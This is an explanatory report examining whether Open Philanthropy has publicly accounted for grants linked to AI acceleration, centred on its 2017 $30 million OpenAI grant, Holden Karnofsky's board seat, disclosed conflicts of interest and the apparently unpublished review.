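# How Open Philanthropy Has Publicly Accounted for Grants Linked to AI Acceleration

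## The funder, the criticism and how to judge a public account

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that has funded work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence since 2015 and has become the largest philanthropic funder of that work. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the grants it recommends are funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

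Critics, some of whom share Open Philanthropy's fears about AI, say that its money and people helped speed up the development it considers dangerous. They point mainly to three cases. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Some of Open Philanthropy's advisers, staff and grantees have founded or joined companies that build the most advanced AI systems or sell the data and training environments used to make them. In 2025 three employees of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI with Open Philanthropy's support, left to found one such company, Mechanize.

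The charge is serious by the organisation's own reasoning. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that safety needs charitable money because companies collect the rewards for advancing capabilities (what AI systems can do) almost immediately, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. A grant that advanced capabilities would fund work that companies already fund, and would add to the danger the charity set out to reduce.

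The dispute is about whether the grants did harm and whether anyone has given a retrospective accounting of them. A retrospective accounting is a public statement of what the funder expected a grant to do, what the grant did, whether it was a mistake, and what changed as a result.

### Who recommends and who pays

Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and a separate legal entity awards the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists those entities: a public charity, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends gifts), a social welfare organisation and the Good Ventures Foundation, which has no full-time staff. Good Ventures reported that in 2023 it paid for $575 million of grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and about $4 million in other areas. The common phrase "Open Philanthropy funded X" is therefore shorthand for saying that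 its staff recommended the grant and another entity, usually Good Ventures, paid for it.

The arrangement grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, about three months after the OpenAI grant.

The donors' role in grant decisions has varied. In the earliest days, getting a grant approved meant emailing Tuna. In 2016, a recommendation needed sign-off from both Tuna and Karnofsky. Staff later made many decisions on their own, and then the donors became more involved again. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in Open Philanthropy's progress report for 2023 that the donors would now have input into some decisions that staff had recently made alone. He added that the organisation had only ever recommended grants and did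 "not ultimately control the distribution of Cari and Dustin's personal resources".

The two sides also have leaders in common. Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmaking staff, and Moskovitz, Berger and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell are also members. Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* described him as a board member and, with Tuna, a main funder. Moskovitz also comments often on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of his remarks on the disputed grants come from there.

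In one of those comments, Moskovitz called his board vote "non-controlling" and attributed his "apparent power" to the lack of other donors for the more unusual causes. He also wrote that he wanted "agency over our grants". He was writing in 2024, after Good Ventures had stopped funding several small areas that some staff favoured. He said he had deferred to others for a long time, until it became too much. In the same discussion, he asked readers to distinguish the organisation from its staff, many of whom disagreed with him. Elsewhere, he declined to summarise Berger's view of a budget question because he did not want to put words in Berger's mouth.

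This division of roles limits what any one person's statement can settle. Moskovitz can say what he believes and, with Tuna, what Good Ventures will pay for. He can say what staff expected when they recommended a grant only if they told him or he read their notes. Berger can change how staff investigate and recommend grants, but he cannot commit the couple's money. Karnofsky led the organisation during the OpenAI grant but has since left, so he can now only describe that past decision, not set policy. If Moskovitz called a grant a mistake, he would not be speaking for Open Philanthropy, and staff could still publicly disagree with him if he defended it.

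Outsiders need not accept the division as an excuse, and Moskovitz does not expect them to. He once suggested giving a lump sum to an intermediary, so that Good Ventures could say it did not choose the grants. His team told him that critics would never accept this, and he came to agree. "In the eyes of the world", Moskovitz wrote, the couple are responsible for whatever follows from their decisions. His example was a 2019 grant to a group that in later years supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney, in work unrelated to the grant. The couple issued a clarification, but it barely changed the story people told in the city. The complaints in the second and third AI cases are also about what people did after they received the money.

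### What the change of name altered

Open Philanthropy said it had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) said the main reason for the new name was the growth of the organisation's work for other donors. It also cited frequent confusion with better-known organisations. Neither of the two announcements mentioned the AI cases. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview published in 2026 by Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, Stanford PACS, Tuna said that Berger had made the decision to change the name.

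The organisation kept its mission, its criteria for choosing causes and its partnership with Good Ventures. Its internal programmes became funds that several donors can join. Good Ventures remains by far the largest donor. Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors.

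Each fund now displays its own featured grants, whereas the programmes used to share one central database. This matters to anyone trying to check old grants, because a featured selection is useful to prospective donors but not very useful to critics looking for failures.

The organisation also changed how much openness it promises. The word "Open" in the old name, chosen in 2014, stood partly for unusual transparency. Staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires. Coefficient Giving wrote that this practice "didn't scale well", and openness is now one value among several. The OpenAI grant dates from the earlier period, so it is fair to judge it by the promises made then. The departures from Epoch AI came in the last months before the name changed, when the organisation was already reconsidering what the old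 name stood for.

### How a grant could speed up AI

AI acceleration means making powerful AI systems arrive sooner than they otherwise would. It is difficult to judge mostly because nobody can observe when they would have arrived otherwise. A grantee may do impressive technical work without accelerating anything, if somebody else would have done the same work just as soon. A small early grant may matter more than a large later one.

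The most obvious way a grant can speed up AI development is by paying for researchers and computing and letting a laboratory operate for longer. This can happen even when the funder cares only about safety, because the recipient may spend a general support grant on any of its work, which frees other funds. But Tuna herself describes "extremely strong commercial incentives to accelerate AI capabilities". If many investors are willing to fund a laboratory, a charitable dollar may replace one of theirs and change little.

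The effects of funding talent are harder to trace, and the same facts can support either praise or criticism. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to a student-run summer programme that became MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and it reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Berger presents the grant as an early bet that succeeded, and notes that alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. A critic can read the same figures as evidence that the programme supplies skilled people to the firms building the technology. Which reading is right depends on what the alumni do at those companies and whom the companies would otherwise have hired.

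Tools include data, software, training environments and tests. Tuna says that Coefficient Giving funds, among other things, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so that the public can see what the most advanced systems can do. Developers can use the same results to find weaknesses and fix them. Epoch AI works in this area, which is one reason it drew attention when three of its employees left for a company that builds training environments.

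The last route is legitimacy. When a funder known for worrying about AI backs a laboratory or takes a seat on its board, recruits and other donors may conclude that the laboratory is the responsible choice. Publicity about the power of AI can have a similar effect on investors, even if the publicist didn't intend it. This route leaves the least evidence of the four, because people rarely write down that a funder's reputation swayed their decision, while bank transfers and changes of employer leave records.

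### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky set out the organisation's general defence of risky grants in 2016, and when he stepped down as chief executive Open Philanthropy counted it among the ideas that "remain central" to its grantmaking. Hits-based giving means funding many projects that may fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. Open Philanthropy said it was willing to support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value is high enough. Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. The first is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the second has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, he rates them equally. The worst outcome in this example is losing the money. If the second grant also had a 10% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected value would fall to zero, but a funder who recorded those deaths as just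 another failed grant would not notice the difference. Karnofsky did advise grantmakers to ask beforehand how much damage a project could do if it were misguided, and to be more cautious the greater the potential damage. He gave no rule for deciding afterwards how to weigh a grant that may have done harm against the successes. He also noted that his list of great philanthropic successes was based on the size of their impact, not on whether the impact was good.

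### Five tests of an account

Philanthropy has what Coefficient Giving calls "poor feedback loops". A company that keeps misjudging its market runs out of money, but a funder learns from a bad grant only if it chooses to examine the results. Coefficient Giving says its staff make grants and "evaluate their impact afterwards", and in *Our Story* Moskovitz and Tuna write that they keep learning from their mistakes. These statements don't mention specific grants, so readers cannot check them.

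A hypothetical grant shows what a reader could check. A foundation gives a laboratory $2 million to build a public test of how well AI systems write software, so that governments have early warning of dangerous abilities. Three years later, one government uses the test, and two AI companies train their systems to score well on it.

| The account should | A statement that passes | A statement that fails |
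|---|---|---|
| State the original prediction | "We expected two governments to adopt the test, and we saw a one-in-ten chance that companies would train on it." | "We made the grant to help make AI safe." |
| Report the result | "One government uses it. Two companies train on it." | "The laboratory has grown and enjoys wide respect." |
| Compare the result with the counterfactual | "A university planned a similar test for the next year, so we probably brought the companies' gains forward by some months." | "The companies would have found something to train on anyway." |
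| Give a judgement | "It was a reasonable bet at the time, and it did more harm than good." | "The grant taught us a great deal." |
| Name a change in practice | "We now fund such tests only if half the questions stay secret." | "We take these concerns seriously." |

The prediction has to predate the outcome, ideally in a dated document, because people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. This standard came from within Open Philanthropy. In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky committed to publishing enough about a decision for readers to understand the main pros and cons, the key premises and the process, even if the write-up did not persuade them.

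The counterfactual, what would have happened without the grant, is the hardest part to judge because nobody can observe it. The failing answer in the table may be true, but it fails because readers can't check it, whereas they could check whether the university's plan existed. A funder should also treat good and bad results the same way. Coefficient Giving says that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" and counts the later achievements of its grantees among its own results. It should therefore trace the bad effects of its grants just as far, and ask in both cases what would have happened anyway.

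In the progress report for 2023, Berger wrote that he "personally made a mistake in not objecting" to the grant that bought Wytham Abbey, an English manor house. He had failed to foresee the harm to the reputations of people and organisations that had no part in the purchase. The case has nothing to do with AI, but his short admission identifies a person, a decision and an error, which is the kind of judgement the fourth test requires.

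A funder has fair reasons not to publish a full account of every grant. Some facts are confidential. When a forum user asked what Karnofsky had achieved on OpenAI's board, Moskovitz replied that he was unsure how much could be made public "for legal reasons". A funder in that position can still say that it is withholding something and give its verdict on the grant. Reviews also take time that staff could spend making new grants, and the technical AI safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025. Karnofsky also worried that grantmakers who think ahead to the public write-up will avoid good projects that are hard to explain. These are reasons to reserve full accounts for grants that are large, disputed or possibly harmful, and a $30 million grant to an AI laboratory meets all three criteria.

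A funder can pass all five tests without admitting an error. For example, the invented foundation might reply that it had foreseen and quantified the risk of companies training on the test. It might say that the university's version was only weeks behind, so the companies gained almost nothing, and that the government's use of the test was worth far more than those few weeks. It might then say that it would make the same grant again, but that it now asks every applicant about this risk because it has seen how quickly companies pick up such tests. Readers who doubt the claim about the university can ask the university.

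## 2017 to 2021: the OpenAI grant and the review that was promised

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory, about fifteen months old, that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. The money was general support, not tied to safety research. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director at the time, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

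Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for the grant the same month, "largely because of its size and unusual structure". The grant investigator reviewed this summary but did not write it, and OpenAI's staff also reviewed it before publication, so it may leave out doubts that Open Philanthropy discussed in private. It is still a dated public statement of what Open Philanthropy hoped the grant would achieve. Good Ventures repeats the terms and the central argument in its own entry for the grant.

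### General support and a board seat

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed unrestricted support for the whole laboratory, and that proposal became the grant. A grant for safety research alone would have been easier to defend later. It might not have differed much in practice, since OpenAI could have moved its other money from safety to capabilities, but it would have given Open Philanthropy less reason to expect a say in how the laboratory was run.

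Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI was "likely beneficial on its own", but it wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, and above all on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings and other business. He expected to argue for alignment research (making AI systems do what their designers intend) where there was promising work to do, for close analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups worried about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

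A contributor to *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed the common criticism that Open Philanthropy bought the seat. The contributor recalled that Sam Altman, who led OpenAI, was not selling a seat to close a deal. He had invited Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal, and new ventures commonly give their major backers a place on the board. If this is right, OpenAI was not desperate for the money, which helps the grant's defenders. But a much smaller grant might then have secured the same seat, a possibility Open Philanthropy did not address in 2017.

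### Why the funder wanted to be inside a laboratory

Open Philanthropy was looking for organisations in industry that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, which could change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The organisations also had to be advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. Relying largely on its technical advisers, Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, fitted best. A third company, Vicarious, published too little for Open Philanthropy to be confident about it.

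Open Philanthropy expected such organisations to matter in several ways. If industry pulled ahead of universities, safety researchers would increasingly need to work at a company or a laboratory like OpenAI. A leading laboratory that took the risks seriously would make the subject more respectable and give researchers a career in it. Its leaders would also have a say in policy if transformative AI seemed close. Open Philanthropy also hoped the partnership would help it get to know top researchers and learn which ways of reducing risk looked practical.

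Open Philanthropy called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with it, but the two had not always agreed. When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but might also increase them if, for example, it became important to keep some breakthroughs secure against misuse and accidents. OpenAI had since published material closer to the view that broad distribution might increase the risks. Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement, though it said it would not be surprised if new disagreements arose.

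A friendly director would have had less to change if OpenAI's leaders already shared the funder's concerns. If they did not, he would have been one vote among several, with little power to overrule them. The grant therefore made most sense if the leaders were sympathetic but undecided, so that regular conversation could shift their plans. Open Philanthropy described the relationship in roughly those terms, citing shared values, different starting assumptions and uncertainty on both sides.

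### The reasons for the size

Open Philanthropy expected readers to wonder why the OpenAI grant was so much larger than its others in the field. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million, an eighth of the OpenAI grant, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group devoted to the risks of AI (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). In all of 2016, Open Philanthropy's recommendations outside GiveWell's top charities totaled a little over $100 million.

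Open Philanthropy wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", but it offered some notes. It repeated that it was generally willing to spend heavily on a small chance of a very large effect. It argued that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived sooner than expected, within 20 years or even earlier. In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan well for events more than ten years away, and argued that a close relationship with a leading laboratory would be useful in many possible futures, whereas a single line of research might suit only one.

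The forecast about OpenAI's importance was good. Few people outside the field had heard of the laboratory in 2017, and it later released ChatGPT. But the grant was worthwhile only if Karnofsky could also influence what OpenAI did, and Open Philanthropy gave no probability for that on the page.

In the last note, Open Philanthropy wrote that it is often reluctant to provide too much of any one organisation's budget, but was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's because OpenAI had other significant sources of money. It did not give a figure for the share. As a rough comparison, its $30 million grant was small next to the pledges of up to $1 billion that OpenAI's founding backers had announced, but not far below what Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave. Musk donated $38 million during OpenAI's early years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over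 OpenAI*, which covers his later lawsuit against OpenAI.

### The disclosed relationships

Open Philanthropy disclosed at the foot of the page that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Few funders would have published this so plainly, but the disclosure is two sentences long and does not explain how Open Philanthropy handled the conflict. Its technical advisers had helped it decide that OpenAI was one of the two best candidates, and it consulted them again about the grant. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano took part. Karnofsky, who lived with two of OpenAI's researchers, told an audience that June that he and Cari Tuna gave final approval to grants. Open Philanthropy did not say whether it had changed its usual procedure for this one.

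Earlier on the page, Open Philanthropy also presents the personal ties as an advantage. It expected "informal relationships" between the two staffs, along with their shared location in San Francisco, to help them communicate. That may well have been true, since close friends can speak frankly and an outsider might have taken years to earn the same trust. But close friends are also likely to find each other's plans persuasive, which is a reason to ask someone else to check the judgement that OpenAI was well led. Open Philanthropy discussed the grant with other laboratories and with safety-focused organisations but did not report what they advised.

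### The risk of speeding up AI

The page does not weigh the danger of accelerating AI. Open Philanthropy mentioned that most of OpenAI's work advanced the state of the art, but presented this as a fact about the organisation and a qualification for the grant. It did not consider whether $30 million would help OpenAI advance faster, whether the endorsement would attract recruits and other donors, or whether a second strong laboratory would push DeepMind to hurry. The closest passage, on distributing AI broadly, is about who should have powerful AI rather than how soon they should have it.

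The omission is surprising because the issue follows from Open Philanthropy's own argument about timing. It expected its work to matter most if transformative AI came early, presumably because the world would have had less time to prepare. A grant that made an early arrival more likely would therefore have worsened the situation in which Open Philanthropy hoped to be useful. The effect might have been tiny, and the benefits of the board seat might have far outweighed it, but the page gives no estimate of either.

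Staff may have considered the question despite this gap. Karnofsky told the June audience that Open Philanthropy asked staff to include predictions, concerns and ways a grant could go wrong in internal write-ups. If staff completed the usual form for OpenAI, the organisation's files may contain a dated answer. The 2016 essay on hits-based giving had committed Open Philanthropy to publishing enough for readers to understand a decision's main pros and cons. The grant page explains the pros well, but the only cons it gives are a past disagreement with OpenAI, the chance of future ones and the disclosed relationships.

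### What Karnofsky said in June 2017

Three months later, an audience member raised the question in public at a San Francisco event on 6 June. He told Karnofsky he had heard "a good amount of concerns" that OpenAI would contribute directly to bad outcomes. He accepted that many people at OpenAI cared about safety, but worried that they were working towards general artificial intelligence rather than the narrow applications one might see at Google. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017), a transcript by an outside contractor, records the answer.

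Karnofsky called the grant a "big risky swing" and agreed that he had some concerns. He explained that funders know how to build an academic field, because they can pay professors and students, but that many of the best researchers and most prestigious jobs were in industry. Open Philanthropy could not make a grant to Google Brain, Google's AI research group, but it could make one to OpenAI. He said the aim was more to help shape OpenAI than to empower it as it stood and speed it up. He thought this could work because OpenAI's founders had good intentions and were willing to give up profit for them, while Open Philanthropy had stronger ties to people who worked on safety.

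Karnofsky also rejected the premise behind much of the worry, that research to make AI more powerful was in a race with research to make it safe, and any gain for the first was a loss for the second. He called this a "pretty misleading way of thinking about it". He expected safety research to become easier as powerful AI came closer, and thought much of the value of early safety research lay in building a community of people used to thinking about the problem. He doubted that ten years of pure safety research, before any progress in capabilities, would be worth much. He therefore cared more about influencing the culture of a leading laboratory than about the race.

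This argument has some merit, since a researcher in 2017 could not test ideas on systems that did not yet exist, and some safety methods can only be developed on capable models. But if the most productive period for safety research comes late, its length matters a great deal. A grant that made powerful AI arrive sooner without shortening that period might do little harm. If the grant also drew in competitors and made the period more hurried, it would take away the time that Karnofsky considered most valuable. His answer did not address this possibility. He said Open Philanthropy would probably write more about the subject later that year.

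Karnofsky added that staff had talked "extensively" with the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and others who knew the subject and shared the questioner's concerns, and had gone through the pros and cons with them. He conceded that this did not make the decision right. Open Philanthropy had therefore heard the objection beforehand, but Karnofsky did not say whether those groups had supported the grant, so it is unclear how strongly its advisers pressed the objection.

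Later that evening, Karnofsky described the possible harm of climate engineering more directly than Open Philanthropy had described the possible harm of helping OpenAI. In answer to a question, he said that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might save humanity or doom it, and could prove a bigger risk than climate change. Open Philanthropy had first funded research on who should be allowed to test or use the technology, and only more recently the scientific work. The two cases differ, since many companies and laboratories were already developing AI, while nobody was reflecting sunlight to cool the planet.

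Other critics objected to the grant online when it became public. Some thought the money should have gone to MIRI, while others distrusted Karnofsky's judgement about AI and did not want him on the board. One argued that paying for a seat made sense only if Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would otherwise go wrong. People also argued about OpenAI's funding. The founders' pledges were not binding, and one rough estimate put OpenAI's costs at $9 million a year. At that rate, the grant alone could have kept it going for about three years. The estimate was an outsider's guess, but it shows that people were asking how long OpenAI's money would last well before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the question.

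### The planned reviews

Open Philanthropy set out how it would judge the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities or to its own thinking. It would check whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, with the talent to make progress towards transformative AI. It would also consider how closely it agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks.

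Staff planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one at the end of the three years, when they would consider a renewal. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks", whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one, or both. These criteria were useful because the grant could have failed to meet them. Neither mentioned acceleration, but a reviewer would have found it hard to judge whether OpenAI was a positive force without considering it.

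Open Philanthropy published a plan for the reviews rather than a promise, and it did not commit to making them public. But it wrote that it and OpenAI would probably publish more as their views developed. A reader in 2017 who knew Open Philanthropy's reputation for openness would have had good reason to expect at least a short public verdict.

In June, when asked how he would compare the success of different projects, Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy had not yet evaluated its past impact as much as it eventually needed to. One reason was that large-scale giving had begun only in 2016. He thought the first sensible time to look back might be about a year away. Open Philanthropy asked staff to attach probabilities to their predictions on its internal forms, and planned to score the predictions a few years later. For example, if a forecaster gave many events an 80% chance, about 80%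 of them should have happened.

Karnofsky acknowledged that work on AI risk is harder to score. Nobody can observe a reduction in the chance of a distant catastrophe, so he proposed intermediate measures, such as how many people worked on safety and how many good papers they wrote. Open Philanthropy would ask its technical advisers how good the people and the research were. This would have been awkward for the OpenAI grant, because the advisers had written some of OpenAI's safety research themselves and a fair review would have needed other judges. Karnofsky's example of good safety research was a recent OpenAI paper with the advisers as its main authors, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. A person repeatedly watched two clips of the robot's movements and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, and the system learned the goal from those choices.

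### OpenAI's change of form in 2019

Two years into the grant, in March 2019, the non-profit OpenAI created a for-profit entity, as Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026) reported from Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to one of Musk's lawyers. In 2025 the for-profit entity became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit, and the non-profit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation.

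Karnofsky had told the June audience that OpenAI's founders would put aside opportunities for profit, and this was part of the 2017 case for the grant. The new entity let them raise money from investors who wanted a return, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to move quickly. It also made further donations much less useful, because a laboratory that could attract billions from Microsoft had little need for another $10 million a year.

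The new structure can also be read more favourably. OpenAI needed much more money than donors were likely to give, and the non-profit's board remained in control of the new company, at least formally. An outright conversion to an ordinary company would have removed even that check. It is hard to find evidence that Karnofsky had anything to do with the structure, though someone defending his time as a director might cite it as the kind of safeguard he had joined to protect. When the change took place, Open Philanthropy had made its last payment for the three-year term less than a year earlier or had yet to make it, so it had an obvious occasion to explain whether the new structure altered its view of the grant.

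### Karnofsky's years on the board

OpenAI's board changed considerably while Karnofsky was on it. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs its membership from OpenAI's tax filings, archived web pages and directors' own profiles. At the end of 2017, Karnofsky was one of six directors, alongside Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Clark. After Musk left in February 2018, Loeber could identify only four members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky. By the end of 2020, the board had eight.

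Karnofsky's influence may therefore have been greatest in early 2018, when he was the only director who had not helped found OpenAI. Money may also have mattered more then. Altman testified in 2026 that some people at OpenAI had feared Musk's departure would make fundraising harder, and Open Philanthropy's grant still had two years to run. This would have been a natural time for a funder with a board seat to ask for safety commitments, but the public evidence does not show whether Karnofsky asked for any.

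He was still a director when OpenAI created its for-profit entity, and OpenAI's announcement of 11 March 2019 lists him on the board. Neither Loeber's timeline nor the 2026 trial coverage records how he voted or what conditions he sought.

Another test of Karnofsky's board seat came towards the end of his time at OpenAI. The software developer Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quoted a press report that a senior scientist and other researchers had asked the board to push Altman out before they left to form Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. The report relied on three unnamed people and dated the departure to 2021. Dario Amodei led the departing group, so if the report is accurate, the complaint reached a board that included Karnofsky, the partner of Amodei's sister. The quoted passage does not mention whether Karnofsky supported the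 researchers, opposed them or stood aside because of the relationship, and each would lead to a different judgement of how useful the seat was.

### His departure in 2021

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021. Loeber attributes the departure to a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then Karnofsky's wife, was helping to start Anthropic with her brother. Loeber found no press release from the time and no exact date, but OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from its website's list of directors between October and November.

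In 2017, as far as the grant page disclosed, Daniela Amodei was connected to OpenAI only through her brother. The conflict grew when she later joined the laboratory, because Karnofsky was then, for a while, helping to govern his partner's employer. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that the siblings were among the employees who left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic. Going by those dates, Karnofsky remained a director for most of a year after they left.

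He had good reason to leave once his wife was running a competitor, and Open Philanthropy can hardly have planned for such unusual circumstances. But the 2017 disclosure had already described the family tie that eventually ended his directorship. Open Philanthropy had made a $30 million partnership depend on one person, whose closest relationships were with people at the organisation he was supposed to oversee. The page named no substitute and gave no plan in case he had to step down.

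Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board on 8 September 2021. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her to take over his seat, but cites no document to support this. A commenter on Loeber's timeline disputes that Karnofsky had the right to choose a successor, because the agreement over the seat had covered only three years. If that is correct, his right to the seat ended around March 2020, and he stayed for another year and a half because the rest of the board was content to keep him. The 2017 page doesn't specify how long the seat would last. Open Philanthropy may have had a guaranteed seat for only the three years it paid for, and the decisions that most worried its critics came later.

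### Evidence of what the seat achieved

Dustin Moskovitz gave the most direct public answer in the forum discussion about the board seat. He described Karnofsky as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that any single director's effect is hard to establish.

Moskovitz is right that a director's influence is hard to demonstrate. Directors usually work through conversation, and a good one may prevent a bad proposal from ever reaching a vote. No one can reasonably expect proof that OpenAI would have behaved worse without Karnofsky, but one can ask for examples, such as a safety team that grew after he argued for it, a policy he helped draft or a research plan that OpenAI postponed. Moskovitz had discussed the history with Karnofsky but gave no examples, though he said he was unsure what he could legally share. Readers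 can't tell from his description whether Karnofsky changed a great deal at OpenAI or almost nothing.

Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, might have filled the gap, since it brought private messages and testimony from several former directors and executives into open court. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. That outcome has little bearing on whether one director made the laboratory safer.

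The reported testimony is mostly about Musk, Altman and Brockman, and much of it concerns events after Karnofsky had left. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), the former director Shivon Zilis recalled that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about not being told beforehand of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, about a year after Karnofsky's departure. If her account is right, the board had not secured even a reliable right to be told about major releases. This is evidence against the idea that the early directors had built lasting oversight, though Karnofsky could fairly reply that he was not there to insist on it.

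Neither Khaleej Times nor Geo News mentions Karnofsky in its account of the testimony. The exhibits in the case, which include emails and text messages among OpenAI's leaders, may contain information about him that reporters left out.

### Whether the review took place

The three-year term ended around March 2020. A forum user later found no further grant to OpenAI in Open Philanthropy's grants database, and could not find the review on the organisation's website or the Effective Altruism Forum. The only answer offered was that OpenAI's change of form had probably made it a less cost-effective recipient, since it now had much better sources of money. Neither the 2017 grant page nor Good Ventures' entry contains a review, and Moskovitz did not cite one when he answered questions about the seat.

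Open Philanthropy may have carried out the reviews and kept them private. Its staff routinely wrote internal assessments, and Karnofsky could have reported back to Tuna each week. A director cannot disclose a laboratory's private business, which would explain why Open Philanthropy published no details, but not why it gave no verdict.

The lack of a second grant is no substitute for that verdict. Open Philanthropy might have concluded that OpenAI was doing harm. It might equally have been pleased with OpenAI and decided that a laboratory backed by Microsoft no longer needed charity, or have let the grant lapse because Karnofsky was staying on the board anyway. Answers to the 2017 questions would have distinguished between these explanations. The public answers up to Karnofsky's departure are thin compared with those questions, even with Moskovitz's later comment on the board seat.

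| Question from 2017 | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Has the partnership made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities? | Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to think about safety and governance. He gave no example of a decision that changed. |
| Has it changed Open Philanthropy's thinking? | Moskovitz's answer about the seat describes no change, and the grant page has no later update. |
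| Is OpenAI still one of the few leading research groups? | Yes. Its later products and Microsoft's investment put this beyond doubt. |
| How closely does Open Philanthropy agree with OpenAI's leaders about the risks? | No published assessment from the end of the term. Loeber attributes Karnofsky's departure to a family conflict of interest, not to a disagreement. |
| Is OpenAI a significant positive force for reducing risk? | No published verdict from the end of the term. Open Philanthropy's database showed no second grant, for which there are several possible reasons. |
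| Is Open Philanthropy's involvement tangibly helping OpenAI to become one? | Moskovitz wrote that a director's counterfactual influence is hard to establish. |

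## How Moskovitz and Karnofsky answered the charge that the grant sped up AI

No review of the grant has become public, so the public case that it did not speed up AI depends mostly on informal remarks by Dustin Moskovitz in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and by Holden Karnofsky on a podcast.

### Moskovitz's counterfactual

A forum user asked how Open Philanthropy had used its influence on OpenAI's board. Moskovitz replied several times and recalled that Sam Altman had casually invited Open Philanthropy to join in. The list of Moskovitz's comments doesn't show dates for these replies, but their position in it places them between early 2023 and April 2024, more than a year after Karnofsky left the board.

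Moskovitz suspected that the user was really asking whether the benefits of the seat outweighed the possible harms of the grant. He thought this worry came from a mistaken belief that Open Philanthropy had helped create OpenAI. After reviewing some of the messages from 2016 and discussing the events with Karnofsky, he put the probability that OpenAI would not have started at "effectively 0%".

He then said he thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have had less runway (time it could keep operating on the money it had), so it would most likely have held its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit entity sooner. Alternatively, the other early funders might have made larger commitments. When a user asked whether he therefore believed the grant had basically no effect on acceleration, he said yes. He added that he hoped Open Philanthropy had "actually slowed acceleration by participating",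 and was quite sceptical that it had added any.

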